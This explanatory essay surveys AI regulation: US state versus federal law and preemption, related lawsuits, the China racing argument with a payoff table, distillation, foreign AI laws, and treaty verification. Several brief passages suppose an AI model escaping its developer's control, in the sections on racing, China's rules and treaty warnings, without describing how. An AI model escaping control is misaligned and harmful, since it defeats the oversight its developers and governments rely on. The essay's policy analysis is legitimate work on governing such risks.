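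A bad credit rating eventually shows up in defaults, but a lenient AI regulator might look successful for years if the accidents it should prevent are rare. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 5% yearly chance of a disaster and a careful one's have 1%. The careless regulator still has a 77% chance of a clean record after five years. To revoke its licence before a disaster, the government would need its own experts to examine the regulator's tests.

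## Which government should write the rules

In the two-firm example, if a rule binds only firm A, firm B takes most of the market. A law can slow a race only if it applies to most of the companies in it, and each level of government can regulate a different group of companies.

A law's reach depends partly on whether it applies to companies based in a jurisdiction or to companies that sell there. A developer can escape the first kind of law by moving, but it can escape the second only by giving up its customers in that jurisdiction. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies deploy in the state, so a San Francisco developer that deploys one there has to obey it. A law based on sales still can't do much about a foreign company with no local customers, or about a model that anyone can download.

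### State law or one federal law

The best argument for state law is that states have already acted. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted safety laws by late September 2026, when News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

States can also try out different rules. New York set a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and Illinois added a yearly audit. But it is hard to compare how these rules affect safety, because every state regulates the same few developers. If a developer hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois, any improvement in its models' safety probably reaches other states too, so comparing Illinois with a state that doesn't require audits wouldn't show whether they work. Legislators will mostly learn whether companies can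 comply and how much it costs them.

Supporters of a single federal law argue that complying with many different state laws is a burden. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" that are especially hard on start-ups. The complaint is fair when applied to laws covering any business that uses AI to choose employees or borrowers, but weak when applied to the state laws on frontier developers, which exempt nearly every start-up and share much of their text. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a developer can meet all of them by reporting ordinary incidents within 72 hours and those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24.

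National security is a better reason for federal rules. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified information, which a state emergency agency doesn't have. In *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to make sure national security agencies can understand frontier models' capabilities. States also can't control chip exports or negotiate with China.

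State rules also raise a democratic objection. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California, so if California required three months of testing before release, Texans would wait too, without having voted for anyone who wrote the rule. The courts may not help them, since in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of the pigs live in other states. Congress can set a national rule instead, but if that rule is weak and forbids stricter state rules, no state can correct the mistake.

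### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate's version, states that refused to stop risked losing federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the plan, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release that takes the opponents' side. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the ten years to five and exempt certain laws, but the deal collapsed, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounts. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

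Another attempt that year, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

Trump's December order then assigned work to federal agencies. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that the order doesn't itself invalidate any state law. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some of their broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The Justice Department had to form a task force to sue states, and formed it in January 2026.

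In March the White House told Congress what it wanted a federal law to say. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, lists three subjects that the plan would close to the states:

- AI development
- uses of AI for activities that would be lawful without it
- developers' liability when other people use their models illegally

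A ban on states regulating AI development could eliminate their safety laws, and the plan offers little to replace them. CSET notes that frontier risks are not a major focus of the plan and suggests the administration would prefer to bar state rules on them and write no federal ones.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a different bargain, combining federal rules with a three-year override of state laws. The override would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

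### The administration in court

In April 2026, the Justice Department intervened against a state AI law for the first time, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI to block Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

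A judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI's deadline for making that request ran from the adoption of any replacement law, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. Colorado replaced the law in May and dropped the diversity provision (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026). The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but Governor Polis had been asking them for a rewrite for two years. The new law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

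The administration also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and the company has appealed. The decision therefore does little to clarify how far free speech protects AI models. Neither lawsuit concerns a state law on frontier safety.

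### After the November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The three current federal bills (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act) would each set a federal minimum and allow stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Developers would have to follow both federal and state rules, so the bills don't address the complaint that developers face many different sets of rules.

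A federal law still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour a light-touch bill. WilmerHale counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on that count Democrats would need 34 and 12 more.

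One possible deal would give Trump the override of state laws he wants in exchange for stricter federal rules. It would be a good trade for safety only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the state laws they replaced and were in force when those laws lapsed. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

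### The objection about China

Opponents of regulation argue that if the United States slows its own companies, China will take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view in detail before rejecting it. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. On this view, if AGI is possible soon and whoever controls it first can overpower everyone else, a country that waits risks losing its independence as well as its market share. An authoritarian government that controlled AGI first could use it to make its rule permanent.

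Caution might not make AI much safer, because researchers may need the most advanced models to learn how to control them. It would also delay new medicines. Once AI systems speed up AI research, a country that is a few months behind could be unable to catch up. The table applies Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration to the two countries, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
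|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | 2 each |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises risks the winner can't escape: it may lose control of its own AI, or a frightened rival may start a war to stop it. Suppose that each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 by making a catastrophe more likely. Racing alone then gives a country 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. But if the other country races, holding back gives −1.5 and racing gives −1. Each country therefore wants to hold back only if it expects the other to. If the reduction is below 1, both race, and if it is above 2, holding back is better whatever the other does. The original payoffs only rank the outcomes,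 so these thresholds have no real-world units.

The argument therefore depends on how dangerous racing is and whether one country's restraint would change what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be right against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

### How large the American lead is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best downloadable American model was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models trailed by six to seven months in hacking ability. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

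A three-month lead is small enough that the kind of rule matters a great deal. If every American release had to wait two months for testing while development continued, American models would reach customers two months later, but the delay would not grow with each new model. If a limit on development slowed American companies by 20% while Chinese companies kept their pace, however, a three-month lead would be gone in 15 months. The objection is therefore strong against limits on development that bind only American companies, but weak against disclosure laws. It also supports rules that protect model weights, because stealing them can erase any lead in a day.

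The harm from a release delay also depends on how Chinese developers keep up. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters reported in November that an American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

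If the American official is right about how much distillation matters, the objection to release delays is much weaker. A Chinese company can't train on an American model's answers until it can get them, so delaying the release would hold back both countries. If distillation matters less, a delay would do more harm to the United States.

### What China requires

China already regulates AI products more closely than the United States does in some respects. Since 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the authorities. For public chatbots, registration works much like a licence. A 2024 technical standard for the security assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Since September 2025, companies have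 also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

China's chatbot rules mainly cover what a chatbot tells people, including whether its answers suit the Communist Party. They don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. A Chinese company could therefore spend months making its chatbot politically acceptable without checking whether the model could escape the company's control.

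Recent Chinese statements weaken the claim that China is certain to race ahead on AI regardless of the danger. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But China has only announced the legislation and standards, and it may enforce the standards gently on companies it wants to win.

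### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has relied on its existing regulators and on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

South Korea chose a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks. The law also sets duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as health care. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter takes in that much every 16 seconds. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

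Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, imposes no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The cabinet adopted a national AI plan under the law that December. This approach could work in a country where companies care about official disapproval, but it gives the government little power over a foreign developer that ignores the advice.

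### Whether companies follow EU rules everywhere

A company that wants European customers may apply EU rules everywhere if separate products would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Apple, for example, put the EU's required charging port on new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

Frontier models suit this pattern because they are expensive to train. A developer that tests a model for the AI Office has also tested it for its American customers, and OpenAI wrote a single governance document for both California and the EU. A label or a warning is easier to confine to Europe. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main privacy rights in the EU's GDPR to customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe to terms under American law.

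Companies have also released products later in Europe.

| Product | American release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

In 2024 Meta's licence for its new image-reading Llama models also excluded people and companies based in the EU. But all of this happened before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied. Where companies or regulators gave a legal reason, it was usually privacy or competition law. The delays show that companies will make Europeans wait, but not that safety testing would be the cause.

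### What a treaty would have to verify

Governments could answer the objection about China by slowing down together, if each could check that the others were complying. To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and whether they are training a model or serving customers. They would also need to test the resulting models without learning enough to copy them.

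Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. But missing even a small share of the chips matters. If a country had 5 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and concealed 1% of them, the hidden chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 47 days, running at half their top speed. Sellers' records may not be enough to track chips. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 he had been unaware that a customer, Megaspeed, was diverting the company's chips to China. Better algorithms and distillation add to the difficulty by letting a developer do more with hidden chips.

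Official talks are far from this kind of inspection, and none of the forums described here can inspect a data centre. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The July 2026 talks covered distillation. China joined the first global summit on AI safety, in Britain in 2023, and summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments, with the first full session of the dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026.

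Governments could start by promising to warn one another when a model escapes its developer's control. They could partly check compliance without inspectors, because victims can complain if a model breaks into foreign computers. The warnings wouldn't slow anyone down, but they would give each government some evidence about whether the others keep their word.
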